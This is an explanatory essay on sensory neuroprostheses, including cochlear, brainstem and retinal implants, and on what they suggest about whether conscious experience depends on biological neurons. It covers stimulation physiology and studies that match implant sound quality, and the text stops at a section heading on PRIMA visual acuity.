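# What Sensory Implants and Artificial Brain Circuits Show about Whether Experience Depends on Biological Neurons

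## What is substrate dependence, and how can an implant bear on it?

A neuroprosthesis is a device that exchanges signals with the nervous system to restore or replace a lost function. The best-known sensory example is the cochlear implant, which gives deaf and severely hard-of-hearing people access to sound. Surgeons had implanted more than one million by 2022, according to *A Neuroelectronic Interface with Microstructured Substrates for Spiral Ganglion Neurons*. A microphone and processor worn on the head turn sound into a pattern of electrical pulses. A thin strip of metal contacts inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, delivers the pulses to the auditory nerve. Other neuroprostheses, most still experimental, produce spots of light in blind people or feelings of touch that seem to come from a paralysed hand. Conscious sensory experiences like these are called percepts.

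Cochlear implants bear on the philosophical question of whether experience depends on the physical make-up of living neurons or whether other materials could support it too. A person hearing through an implant does not prove that other materials can, because everything from the spiral ganglion onward is still the person's own living tissue. The implant needs spiral ganglion neurons, the cells whose fibres form the auditory nerve. A human cochlea typically contains about 30,000 of them, and most modern implants have no more than 24 electrodes to stimulate them. *Evaluation of Spiral Ganglion Lesions by Electrophysiological Measures* reports that about 2% to 72% of these neurons survive in implant users, which would leave between 600 and 21,600 out of 30,000. According to NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, the auditory nerve carries the signals to the brain, which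 recognizes them as sound.

### Experience, roles and realizers

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of consciousness, in which an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. A microphone responds to sound, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

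A causal role is a pattern of causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses pain as its example. Tissue damage causes pain, which causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. The physical process that carries out this role in a given creature is called the role's realizer. Functionalism is the view that a state's causal role determines which mental state it is, whatever physical process carries out that role, just as anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view much of its early support in 1967. He argued that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that a single kind of physical state is unlikely to underlie pain in all of them.

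A substrate is the material and physical mechanisms that make up a system, such as living neurons or silicon. Substrate dependence is the view that experience requires particular physical features of its substrate, beyond the functional organization they support. In this strict sense, it implies that a system could have exactly the right pattern of causes and effects and still lack the experience because its substrate lacked the required features. This is a stronger claim than that only certain materials can produce the pattern. If only living neurons could produce the pattern involved in hearing, no silicon system could hear, but functionalism might still be true, because the material would matter only for its ability to produce that pattern. Some biological functions do seem to require particular materials, and Seth gives digestion, blood circulation and metabolism as examples.

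An implant can therefore count against one of these claims but not the other. A device that did a neuron's job well enough for neighbouring neurons to keep working as before would show that metal and silicon can do that job, but not whether experience accompanies it.

The opposing view, substrate independence, holds that any material can support conscious experience if it is suitably organized. Seth doubts the unrestricted version because some materials may be unsuitable. He uses "substrate flexibility" for the weaker idea that conscious states might occur in some materials other than carbon-based biological ones, though not necessarily in all. The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Schwitzgebel treat flexibility as a matter of degree in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. Only a very narrow range of physical things can be a hydrogen atom, whereas a computer's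 hard drive can be solid state, optical or magnetic. A cup can be made of glass or ceramic, but not air.

They add that the answer depends on how specifically one describes the thing. A corkscrew can be made from many materials, but far fewer would work for a moulded plastic corkscrew of one exact shape. Likewise, many substrates might support some experience or other, while very few might support hearing a piano just as people with healthy ears hear it. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that a substrate unlike the human one may well be unable to support humanlike consciousness. They base their case for flexibility on the likely variety of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, whose experience could be very unlike ours. Implants can provide evidence only about the human case, because the people who use them have human brains.

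Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties of living systems. The philosopher John Searle introduced a version in which conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states. Seth uses the term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues partly that neurons, like all living cells, constantly maintain themselves, and that this upkeep may be inseparable from their signalling. For instance, some spikes appear to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, a non-living device could in principle have the relevant property.

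Seth's version is also harder to refute with an implant than it may seem. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, so the view does not single out the chemistry of human neurons. A person with a silicon part in the brain is still a living system. Even if that part helped to realize an experience, it could still be true that only living systems are conscious. The result would instead refute a stronger claim, that every working part of what realizes an experience must itself be alive.

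### How a neuron signals

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, according to the review *Electrical Stimulation of Cells* (Kadan-Jamal, Wronowski and colleagues, 2025). Molecular pumps maintain this voltage by moving sodium ions out of the cell and potassium ions in, while potassium channels let some potassium leak back out. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down by varying amounts.

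If the voltage rises to about −50 millivolts, sodium channels open. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage inside the cell to roughly +30 or +40 millivolts. The sodium channels then close, potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the membrane returns to its resting voltage. This brief reversal is called a spike, or action potential. It travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. There it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the narrow gap and moves the next cell's voltage towards or away from its threshold.

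A neuron conveys the strength of its input largely through how often it fires. Its spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input does not normally produce a bigger spike.

### How an electrode makes a neuron fire

An electrode has to convert the current in a wire, which is a flow of electrons, into a current of ions in tissue. It can do this by attracting and repelling ions at its surface, with no electrons crossing into the surrounding fluid, or through chemical reactions that pass electrons to and from the fluid. The reactions are riskier because they can produce hydrogen peroxide and other substances that harm cells.

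A negative, or cathodic, pulse makes the fluid just outside a nearby membrane more negative. Sodium channels respond to the voltage difference between the inside and outside of the cell, which the pulse shrinks. If the outside drops by 20 millivolts while the inside barely changes, a resting difference of −70 millivolts becomes −50, and the channels open. No wire has to carry current into the cell. All clinical neural implants in use when *Stimulation Strategies for Improving the Resolution of Retinal Prostheses* appeared in 2020 worked from outside the cell in this way.

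The usual measure of a pulse's size is its charge, which equals current multiplied by time. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, delivered pulses through tiny electrodes in the touch area of the brain in two men with spinal cord injuries. Each pulse began with a negative phase lasting 200 microseconds, and one of the currents they tested was 50 microamperes:

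50 × 10⁻⁶ amperes × 200 × 10⁻⁶ seconds = 10 × 10⁻⁹ coulombs, or 10 nanocoulombs.

That is the charge of about 62 billion electrons. After a pause of 100 microseconds, the stimulator reversed the current and delivered 25 microamperes, half the original strength, for 400 microseconds, twice as long. This is again 10 nanocoulombs, so the two phases cancel. *An Anodic Phase Can Facilitate Rather Than Weaken a Cathodic Phase* explains that without the second phase, charge would build up at the electrode and drive reactions that corrode the metal and poison the tissue.

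Ten nanocoulombs is a fairly ordinary dose for intracortical microstimulation, which passes small pulses through electrodes inserted into the cortex. Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues (2023), in *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation*, put the threshold for restoring sensation or movement at 3 to 10 nanocoulombs per phase, with intensities adjustable up to about 20. They also cite a proposed safety limit of 4 nanocoulombs. That limit would leave little room, because 4 nanocoulombs corresponds to 20 microamperes in Hughes and colleagues' set-up, and their participant could barely detect that on most electrodes. The longer record is reassuring. UPMC (2026), the medical centre linked to the University of Pittsburgh, reported that five volunteers had received 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years of implant time without a serious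 adverse event.

A pulse rarely activates only one neuron. In anaesthetized mice, Wu and colleagues found that cells within 100 micrometres of the electrode could respond to as little as 10 microamperes, while cells 800 micrometres away needed about 80. Distance is not the only factor, because pulses also excite axons passing near the electrode's tip. Spikes then travel along those axons in both directions and, through synapses, activate neurons well beyond the electrode's direct reach, as *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* describes. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues observed this spread in three macaque monkeys. Single pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes evoked spikes with delays of up to 12 milliseconds, far longer than the pulse, typically followed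 by a quiet period of up to 150 milliseconds.

The electrode only triggers the spike. The neuron's own channels produce it, using ion concentration differences that the neuron's pumps have built up, and living synapses determine where the activity goes next.

### Where the devices enter

Each sense has a chain of cells that leads from the body's surface to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The chain begins with a receptor, which turns a physical event into an electrical signal. In hearing, the receptors are the hair cells of the cochlea. They excite the spiral ganglion neurons, whose fibres run to the brainstem, and further relays lead through the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, to the auditory cortex. In vision, photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells and then to retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The main route then runs through the thalamus to the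 visual cortex. In touch, nerve endings in the skin send spikes along peripheral nerves to the spinal cord and brainstem, then through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex.

Devices enter these chains at different stages. A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the surviving spiral ganglion neurons and nerve fibres, as *Guiding Cochlear Implant Electrode Insertion Using Impedance Measurements* describes. An auditory brainstem implant enters one stage later, where the auditory nerve would normally deliver its signals. Retinal implants stimulate bipolar cells or ganglion cells in eyes that have lost their photoreceptors, while optogenetic therapy uses no electrodes in the retina and instead gives surviving cells there a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Visual cortex implants, like the one tested in two participants in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical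 Visual Prosthesis Testing*, bypass both the eye and the optic nerve. For touch, researchers have placed electrodes in the arm nerves of amputees, as in *Discriminability of multiple cutaneous and proprioceptive hand percepts evoked by intraneural stimulation*, and in the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex.

The deeper an implant's signal enters the sensory pathway, the more of the pathway it skips, but skipping tissue is different from replacing it. A stimulator in the visual cortex sends a new signal into living tissue without any contribution from the retina or thalamus. To replace a piece of tissue, a device would have to receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs as that tissue, so that the cells on either side could keep working as before.

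By that standard, a cochlear implant is a crude replacement for hair cells, because it takes in sound and drives the neurons they used to drive. But few people would locate the experience of a sound in the hair cells, and a device can take over one cause of an experience without replacing the process that realizes it. Philosophers have imagined replacing all of a brain's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time, but no surgeon has done anything like this.

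## What do people hear through cochlear and brainstem implants?

A cochlear implant replaces the function of the hair cells by dividing sound into frequency bands and sending each band to its own electrode. What the user hears depends on how much of the sound this conversion preserves and which nerve fibres the current reaches.

### From microphone to nerve

The microphone turns sound into a varying voltage, which the processor digitizes. A filter bank then splits the signal into frequency bands. Current implants have 12 to 24 electrodes and typically handle frequencies from about 200 to 8,000 hertz (vibrations per second), according to *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience* (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025).

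Next, the processor extracts each band's envelope, the slow rise and fall in its strength, and usually discards the rapid vibration underneath. The envelope's level at each moment sets the size of the pulses on that band's electrode (Lazard, Marozeau and McDermott, 2012, *The Sound Sensation of Apical Electric Stimulation in Cochlear Implant Recipients*).

The processor also has to compress the signal, because an uncomfortably strong pulse is not much stronger than a barely audible one. Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020), in *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, tested ten people whose implants raise loudness by lengthening the pulses. The shortest pulses they could hear lasted 7 to 35 microseconds, depending on the person and electrode, and the longest comfortable ones lasted 13 to 56. That suggests the longest comfortable pulse is roughly twice as long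 as the shortest audible one. A healthy ear can handle sound pressures that differ by a factor of 100,000 or more.

Most processors stagger the pulses sent to neighbouring electrodes, because simultaneous currents would add together in the surrounding fluid. Some also leave out the weaker frequency bands. For example, the coding scheme used by Kopsch and colleagues' participants divides sound into 22 bands and activates only the electrodes for the strongest ones at any moment.

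Marozeau and colleagues connected a processor to a replica electrode array and an oscilloscope to see which electrodes two pure tones would activate. A 250-hertz tone produced pulses on only the deepest of the 20 electrodes. A 1,050-hertz tone activated electrode 14 and, more weakly, electrode 13. Both tones produced 500 pulses per second, so the pulse rate carried no information about the tone. Because the deepest electrode covered all frequencies from 195 to 326 hertz, a steady 300-hertz tone would have produced much the same pulses as the 250-hertz tone, although the two are about three semitones apart.

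Some newer coding schemes also time the pulses on the deepest electrodes to follow part of the rapid vibration. Even so, the nerve mostly receives one or two dozen envelopes.

### Where the current goes

In a healthy cochlea, high frequencies excite hair cells near the base, where sound enters, and low frequencies excite those near the apex, at the far end of the spiral. This orderly layout is called tonotopy. The Greenwood function, named after the hearing researcher Donald Greenwood, describes it. *Frequency Fitting Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithm in Cochlear Implant Users* gives the human version as

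F = 165.4 × (10^(2.1x) − 0.88),

where F is the frequency in hertz and x is the distance from the apex as a fraction of the cochlea's length. Halfway along, x is 0.5:

F = 165.4 × (10^1.05 − 0.88) = 165.4 × (11.22 − 0.88) ≈ 1,710 hertz.

The formula gives about 20 hertz at the apex and 20,700 at the base, close to the limits of human hearing.

An implant relies on this layout, since a spike from a fibre near the apex normally signals a low sound, whatever caused the spike. But the electrode array often stops well short of the apex. If its deepest contact lies at x = 0.3, the formula gives 560 hertz for that place. At x = 0.4, a tenth of the cochlea's length further from the apex, it gives about 1,000 hertz. The processor still sends the lowest frequency band to the deepest contact, so low sounds excite fibres that normally respond to higher ones.

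Measurements in patients show the same shift. The frequencies given here are those of the spiral ganglion neurons, which follow a slightly different map. *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) reports that the deepest contact sat on average at the 410-hertz place with a 28-millimetre array and at the 728-hertz place with a 16.5-millimetre array. Even with the longer array, every electrode stimulated a place with a higher natural frequency than the centre of the electrode's assigned band.

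Current spread also limits how well users can tell frequencies apart. The fluid in the cochlea conducts electricity well, so current from one contact also excites the nerve fibres closest to the next. Two neighbouring contacts may activate largely the same neurons, so 22 contacts provide far fewer than 22 independent channels. Patches of dead neurons make this worse. Dorman and colleagues estimate that frequency resolution in electrical hearing is roughly ten times poorer than normal, and that users can distinguish fewer steps of loudness.

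### Why people thought implants sounded like vocoders

For years, anyone who asked what an implant sounds like was likely to hear a recording from a vocoder, a device engineers developed to study how to transmit speech over telephone lines. Much like an implant, a vocoder first divides speech into frequency bands and measures the energy in each. It then uses those measurements to control the loudness of an artificial sound for each band, and adds the sounds together. The result resembles a harsh whisper if the artificial sounds are bands of noise, and sounds more like a robot if they are pure tones.

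The comparison seemed reasonable because the processing was so similar, and because people with normal hearing who listened to vocoded speech often understood about as much as implant users did. This made vocoders useful for testing speech processing, but it did not show that vocoded speech sounded like what implant users hear, since two sounds can be equally intelligible without being alike.

Surgeons began giving implants to people with single-sided deafness in 2008. Because these listeners have normal or near-normal hearing in the other ear, they can directly compare what they hear through the implant with what they hear naturally. They can listen to a sentence through the implant and then judge whether a recording played to the other ear sounds the same.

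Dorman and his team began such experiments in 2014. Their first patient began losing hearing in one ear at age five and received an implant in it at ten. She immediately dismissed both kinds of vocoder, likening one to a "demented robot". She said the implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door or with a hand over their mouth. In a follow-up with eight listeners, noise vocoders averaged 1.7 out of 10 for similarity and tone vocoders averaged 2.9, according to *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* (Dennison, Berg and colleagues, 2026).

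Some vocoders do better. One of the eight listeners gave high ratings to versions with four and six channels. Kopsch and colleagues built a tone vocoder that copied their participants' coding scheme more closely, and its median rating was 5.9. Ordinary speech with the highest and lowest frequencies filtered out was rated higher, at 6.7.

### Matching one ear to the other

Dorman's team therefore started from natural speech and altered it. A cable carries a clean sentence, such as "The sun is finally shining", straight to the implant. An earphone then plays the sentence to the hearing ear, and the listener says what would make the two sound alike. If the implant's version sounds muffled, the experimenter might remove the high frequencies from the earphone's version. Other controls raise or lower the voice's pitch, flatten its intonation, add a metallic ring, or smear the spectrum, which blurs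 the peaks of energy that distinguish one vowel from another. The experimenter keeps adjusting the sentence until the listener calls the match very close or there are no options left. The listener then rates the similarity, with 10 meaning a complete match. A session takes about half an hour.

Fourteen English-speaking patients reached a mean rating of 8.8 with this method, and more than half of their matches scored at least 9. They needed 3.4 alterations on average, most often filtering, smearing and flatter intonation.

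Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant*, looked more closely at ten patients, from a sample of 30, who had rated their matches 9.5 or higher. All ten had the same 28-millimetre array, but their matches differed considerably. Five kept only a narrow band of frequencies, between 0.6 and 1.6 kilohertz wide, and four of these five wanted at least moderate smearing. Their matches sound muffled. Four others kept a band at least 2.9 kilohertz wide and wanted little or no smearing, so their matches sound relatively clean. The tenth patient kept the full range but added moderate smearing.

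One patient in the muffled group could hear a wide range of pitches through the implant, even though the patient's match contained only frequencies between 400 and 1,000 hertz. When the researchers stimulated single electrodes, the patient matched the deepest one to a tone of 110 hertz and one much nearer the base to 3,575 hertz. Filtering the speech may have imitated the effect of some distortion other than a narrow pitch range, which the team has not identified.

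Voices often sound too high to listeners with shorter arrays, as the place map would predict. Whether a voice sounds male, female or childlike depends partly on its formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth, which are lower in longer vocal tracts. An implant that shifts a man's formants upwards can make him sound like a much smaller person, and new users sometimes compare the effect to Mickey Mouse. To match the sound of their implant, five of six listeners with the 16.5-millimetre array raised the formants by 80 to 320 hertz, and four raised the pitch of the voice by 10 to 80 hertz. The pattern was much the same after about three years of use.

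These listeners had a different make of implant from those with longer arrays, so the processor might have caused the difference. To test this, the team switched off the deepest electrodes in five people with long arrays and reassigned the low frequencies to the remaining ones. The listeners then matched the sound with formants up to 150 hertz higher or a voice pitch up to 20 hertz higher. Array length therefore has an effect of its own, but it does not determine what a particular person will hear. In one patient, the deepest electrode received a band centred on 291 hertz but stimulated the part of the cochlea that normally responds to 1,357 hertz. That should have made voices sound extremely high, but the patient raised the voice pitch by only 15 hertz and rated the match 9.

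Kopsch and colleagues obtained even closer matches from 15 German speakers with another manufacturer's implants. The mean rating was 9.7 out of 10, and ten participants gave a 10. Participants needed only 1.4 alterations on average, and two needed none because clean speech in the hearing ear already sounded like the implant to them. Some participants had age-related hearing loss in the better ear, which would have muffled the comparison sound too. The matches were also partly specific to the sentence, since the mean ratings fell to 8.4 and 8.9 when the researchers applied the same settings to two new sentences.

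No one else can listen through a patient's implant to check these ratings, so Dorman's team tried the procedure on people with two normal ears. They treated one ear as if it had an implant and played speech with known distortions into it, without telling the examiner what the distortions were. The researchers could hear both the target and the match, and they judged that most matches rated 9.5 or higher were close. This supports the method for distortions of ordinary sound, although an implant may add qualities that no earphone can reproduce.

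One patient, a professional sound engineer with a home studio, had the skill and time to look for such qualities. The engineer eventually reached a rating of 10 for one male and two female voices, using alterations that the standard software did not offer, including a constant low drone at 174 hertz. Other patients may hear something similar without being able to name it, which would explain why some say a match lacks something they cannot describe.

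The high ratings indicate that, for many users, a voice heard through the implant sounds close to a muffled, smeared or high-pitched version of an ordinary voice. Artificial input can therefore produce an experience that resembles natural hearing, even though the electrical pulses produce patterns of nerve activity that no natural sound does.

### Tones and melodies

Speech may make an implant seem better than it is, because people can recognize a sentence from very little detail. Simpler sounds reveal more about pitch. Lazard and colleagues stimulated the deepest electrode in five implant users who had some hearing left in the other ear, and asked them to adjust a sound in that ear until it matched. The best match was a complex sound with many components and most of its energy around 523 hertz, rather than a pure tone or plain noise. For three of the five, the frequencies of the components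 were not in the simple ratios that make a musical note sound clean. The users' impaired hearing in the comparison ear may have affected the result.

Marozeau and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten listeners who were deaf in one ear. On average, the listeners matched a 250-hertz tone played through the implant to a 506-hertz tone in the hearing ear, and a 1,050-hertz tone to a 901-hertz tone. The original tones are about 25 semitones apart, or just over two octaves, while the matched tones are only about ten apart. Individual matches varied widely, and neither the electrode's position nor the processor's frequency bands predicted them reliably.

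Some reported mismatches may also come from errors in locating electrodes. *The Greenwood function shows close alignment with pitch* reports that one earlier method overestimated the natural frequency at an electrode's location by about an octave. It found better agreement between the function and perceived pitch in patients with long, flexible arrays and processors that preserve some fine timing.

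The listeners in Marozeau and colleagues' study could also adjust a sound with several components. They chose a much brighter sound, with more high-frequency energy, for the 1,050-hertz tone than for the 250-hertz tone, but the base frequencies they chose for the two tones did not differ significantly. Moving from one electrode to another may therefore change timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet playing the same note, more than pitch. If so, a rising scale might sound more like one note growing brighter than like a series of higher notes.

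That would help to explain why music sounds so poor through implants. Dennison and colleagues used professional audio software to match how speech and music sounded to 11 implant users. The music included songs by the Beatles, Queen and others that the participants knew well. Speech matches averaged 9.3, but music matches averaged 6.7 and ranged from 0 to 9.5. Several participants heard a monotone instead of a melody. One could not match a simple piano tune at all because the available effects could not produce the timbre the participant described. Dennison and colleagues also cite findings that implant users identify musical instruments correctly about 45% of the time, compared with 94% for people with normal hearing. They further cite a finding that 82% of implant users find music unnatural, mechanical or distressing.

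The low music scores also make the high speech scores more believable. Participants who wanted to please the experimenter would have had the same reason to rate both highly.

### Hearing without the auditory nerve

A cochlear implant cannot help someone whose auditory nerve is missing or no longer works. Most adults with this problem have neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on the hearing and balance nerves on both sides of the head. The tumours, or the surgery and radiation used to treat them, eventually destroy hearing. An auditory brainstem implant uses much the same processor as a cochlear implant but stimulates the cochlear nucleus, the group of brainstem neurons that normally receive the nerve's signals.

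According to *Auditory Brainstem Implants* (Wong, Kozin and colleagues, 2019), William House and William Hitselberger placed the first auditory brainstem implant in a 51-year-old woman in 1979. The modern version described in the review has 21 contacts on a small, flat paddle, which surgeons place against the brainstem. They cannot see exactly where the cochlear nucleus lies, so they send test pulses and adjust the paddle according to the electrical responses they record.

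Most people with brainstem implants become aware of everyday sounds and find lip-reading easier, but only a minority can understand speech by sound alone. *Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception* (Bennion, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 patients treated at one American centre since 2018. All 16 could detect sound. Seven took a test of single-syllable words and identified an average of 8% by sound alone, or 26% when they could also see the speaker. Four took a sentence test and averaged 54% by sound alone, but testers gave harder tests only to patients who had managed easier ones. Six of the 16 no longer used the device, and all six still had hearing in the other ear.

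One patient did far better. He was a 34-year-old man who had received an implant on the right at 22 and used it on and off for ten years. After losing his remaining hearing, he received a second implant on the left and began regular listening practice. His scores for sentences by sound alone rose quickly after the second device was switched on:

| Implant in use | After 1 month | After 6 months |
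| --- | --- | --- |
| Right only | 14% | 63% |
| Left only | 40% | 84% |
| Both | 71% | 92% |

A tester read the sentences aloud with their face hidden. Recorded sentences would have made a stricter test, because a live reader's delivery can vary between sessions. Still, the result shows that a person can follow speech with no working auditory nerve on either side. It is weaker evidence about how speech sounds to him. He reported that voices sounded "squealing" at first and more normal later, but nobody compared what he heard with natural sound.

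Engineers have tried to improve these implants by placing electrodes inside the nucleus. Like the cochlea, the nucleus is arranged by sound frequency, but part of that arrangement runs inwards from the surface, where a flat paddle cannot reach it. In a trial with ten patients, surgeons combined surface contacts with 8 or 10 fine electrodes that went 1 to 2 millimetres deep. The deep electrodes needed less current and stimulated the tissue more selectively. But fewer than a quarter of them produced any sensation of sound, compared with 60% of the surface contacts, and the patients understood speech no better than those with ordinary brainstem implants. The developers abandoned the design because of serious side effects.

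Several things probably contribute to the gap between brainstem and cochlear implants:

- **Anatomy.** The spiral ganglion neurons lie in a neat sequence from low to high frequency, and a thin array can follow them along the cochlea. A stiff, flat paddle makes poor contact with the curved nucleus, whose pathways are also harder to target in order.
- **Placement.** The paddle's final position varies a great deal between patients, and current can spread to structures that have nothing to do with hearing. One of Bennion and colleagues' patients became dizzy after long use, and another had uncomfortable sensations in the left arm. Audiologists usually switch off electrodes that cause such effects, leaving fewer for sound.
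- **Damage.** A tumour, or the operation to remove it, may harm neurons in the nucleus that matter for speech.

The evidence on damage is mixed. Wong and colleagues cite early results in which people who were deaf for other reasons did better than those with tumours. *Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants* (Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues, 2023) covers 24 patients, nine of whom were adults who still benefited after a decade. Four of the nine had had tumours and five had not. One person in each group could recognize words and sentences without lip-reading or a list of choices, but the groups are too small to show whether either did better.

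Children did better in the same study. Four reached that level, although the children had slightly fewer working electrodes on average than the adults. None of the children had tumours, but their brains may also have adapted more easily, so their results do not isolate the effect of damage.

In a cochlear implant, the last artificial stage is the metal contact inside the cochlea, and the first native stage is the spiral ganglion neuron that the contact's current makes fire. In a brainstem implant, the two stages are the contact on the paddle and a neuron in the cochlear nucleus.

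## What do people see with retinal implants and optogenetic therapy?

Like cochlear and brainstem implants, retinal treatments excite neurons past the break in a sensory pathway. They can target either of two surviving layers of neurons, and the choice of layer strongly affects whether a user sees a streak of light or a legible letter.

### Which cells survive in a blind retina

The retina is a thin sheet of tissue lining the back of the eye. Light passes through most of its thickness before reaching the photoreceptors at the back. The bipolar cells lie in front of the photoreceptors, and the ganglion cells are near the front surface. The ganglion cells' axons run along that surface to the optic disc, where they leave the eye.

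Retinitis pigmentosa is a group of inherited diseases that kill photoreceptors. It affects about one person in 4,000 and has around 80 known genetic causes, according to ICER (2025), an American institute that assesses new treatments. Night vision and side vision usually go first. About 12% of patients eventually see little more than a moving hand or fingers held up in front of them, and a few lose all perception of light. *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts* (Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that severe end-stage disease destroys about 95% of photoreceptors, 70% of the retina's ganglion cells and only 20% of its bipolar cells.

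Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina, which people use for reading and recognizing faces. In geographic atrophy, an advanced form of the disease, the photoreceptors there die and leave a blind patch. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5 million people have this condition. They usually keep their peripheral vision, so anyone testing a treatment has to distinguish sight through the treated patch from sight through the healthy retina around it.

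### An implant on the retina

The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, is an epiretinal implant, which sits on the front surface of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a processor turns the video into instructions for electrical pulses. The implant receives the instructions wirelessly and delivers the pulses through 60 platinum discs in a 6-by-10 grid. Each disc is 200 micrometres wide, and the centres of neighbouring discs are 525 micrometres apart.

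Vision with the device is much cruder than many researchers expected. They assumed that each disc would produce one small spot of light, or phosphene, so that the grid would work like a stadium scoreboard. Beyeler and colleagues report a best acuity of 20/1,260 with the device, which means that the user has to be 20 feet away from something that a person with normal sight could make out from 1,260 feet. Most users could not tell which way a pattern of stripes ran, and those who could recognize letters took more than 40 seconds to do so.

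Users see light but not neat spots, partly because a single electrode disc covers an area that would normally contain hundreds of photoreceptors. In a healthy retina, some ganglion cells respond when light increases and others when it decreases. The disc excites both kinds together, which natural light rarely does.

### Why dots turn into streaks

Each ganglion cell normally responds to light from one small part of the visual field. If an electrode makes the cell fire, the person sees light in that part of the field, much as a cochlear implant user hears a low sound when current excites a nerve fibre from near the cochlea's apex. The person sees the light in the same place whether the spike began in the cell's body or halfway along its axon, because the same spike reaches the brain.

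When an implant lies directly on the axons of the retina's ganglion cells, current from an electrode excites the cells beneath it, but also unintentionally excites axons passing by on their way to the optic disc. Those axons belong to cells farther out along the same path. The person therefore sees light in all the parts of the visual field those cells normally cover, which together form a streak along the axons' path.

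Beyeler and colleagues tested this explanation with four blind people. Three had an Argus II, and one had an earlier version with 16 electrodes. The researchers stimulated 80 electrodes five times each, asked the participants to draw what they saw, and compared two models. The scoreboard model treated each phosphene as a round blob whose size depended on how far the current spread. The other model added a map of axon paths, based on photographs of 55 human eyes, and a second parameter for how far the effect extended along an axon.

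The axon model predicted the drawings better in all four people, including drawings for electrodes that the researchers had left out when fitting it. In the person with the greatest spread, the effect reached about 1,420 micrometres along the axons but only 437 across them, or about 5 degrees by 1.5 degrees of the visual field. A thumb held at arm's length covers about 2 degrees, so a disc less than half a thumb wide could produce a streak longer than the width of two thumbs.

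The model predicted the phosphenes' orientation less well. It explained 39% to 57% of the variation for three participants, but 2% for the fourth, who drew only thin lines. Drawing errors are unlikely to account for the streaks, because the participants also drew shapes they had explored by touch, which let the researchers measure how accurately they drew.

In *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception*, Hou, Nanduri and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,548 drawings by three Argus II users. When two electrodes were stimulated together, the users were more likely to see two separate phosphenes if the electrodes lay over axon bundles that were further apart. Greater distance along the same bundle did not have this effect, as one would expect if both electrodes excited many of the same axons.

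Changing the length of the electrical pulses might help, but laboratory studies disagree about which length to use. Beyeler and colleagues describe one study that recommended pulses of 100 microseconds or less, and another that found no benefit from short pulses and recommended at least 25 milliseconds. Either limit could reduce how much the implant can vary brightness.

### An implant under the retina

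PRIMA, made by the American company Science Corporation, avoids the axons by sitting behind the retina, where the dead photoreceptors used to be. It is a silicon chip 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, with 378 pixels. Each pixel is 100 micrometres wide and turns light into current, like a solar panel.

Ordinary daylight is far too weak to power the chip. A camera on the user's glasses therefore films the scene, a pocket computer processes it, and a projector in the glasses projects the image onto the chip in bright pulses of near-infrared light. People cannot see this light, so it does not interfere with their remaining natural vision. The glasses are transparent, so users can see the artificial image in the centre and the natural scene around it at the same time. The projector sends 30 pulses a second and makes a point brighter by lengthening its pulses, from 0.7 to 9.8 milliseconds.

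The current acts mainly on bipolar cells, which mostly signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of all-or-none spikes. Jensen, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients*, report that a change of roughly 10 millivolts is needed to open calcium channels at the cell's output end. The cell then releases more of the neurotransmitter glutamate onto the ganglion cells. These fire in response to their normal inputs, which preserves some of the retina's processing between the two layers. The ganglion cells' axons lie about 120 micrometres above the chip. PRIMA users have not reported the distortions that axon stimulation causes, so Jensen and colleagues assume that the chip does not stimulate the axons.

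*Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* (Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that users describe smooth, continuous white lines, even though the electrical pattern on the chip is pixelated. Nobody knows which part of the visual system smooths the pattern. The researchers suggest that eye movements and the tendency to fill in familiar patterns may together produce the effect.

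Users see no colours except shades of white and can distinguish at most about seven levels of contrast. This is enough for black letters on a white page but not for faces. Three users who looked at faces called them "cloud white" or "completely blurred". They could partly make out the outline, hair and nose, and one could also partly see the eyes and lips.

### How sharp PRIMA vision can be

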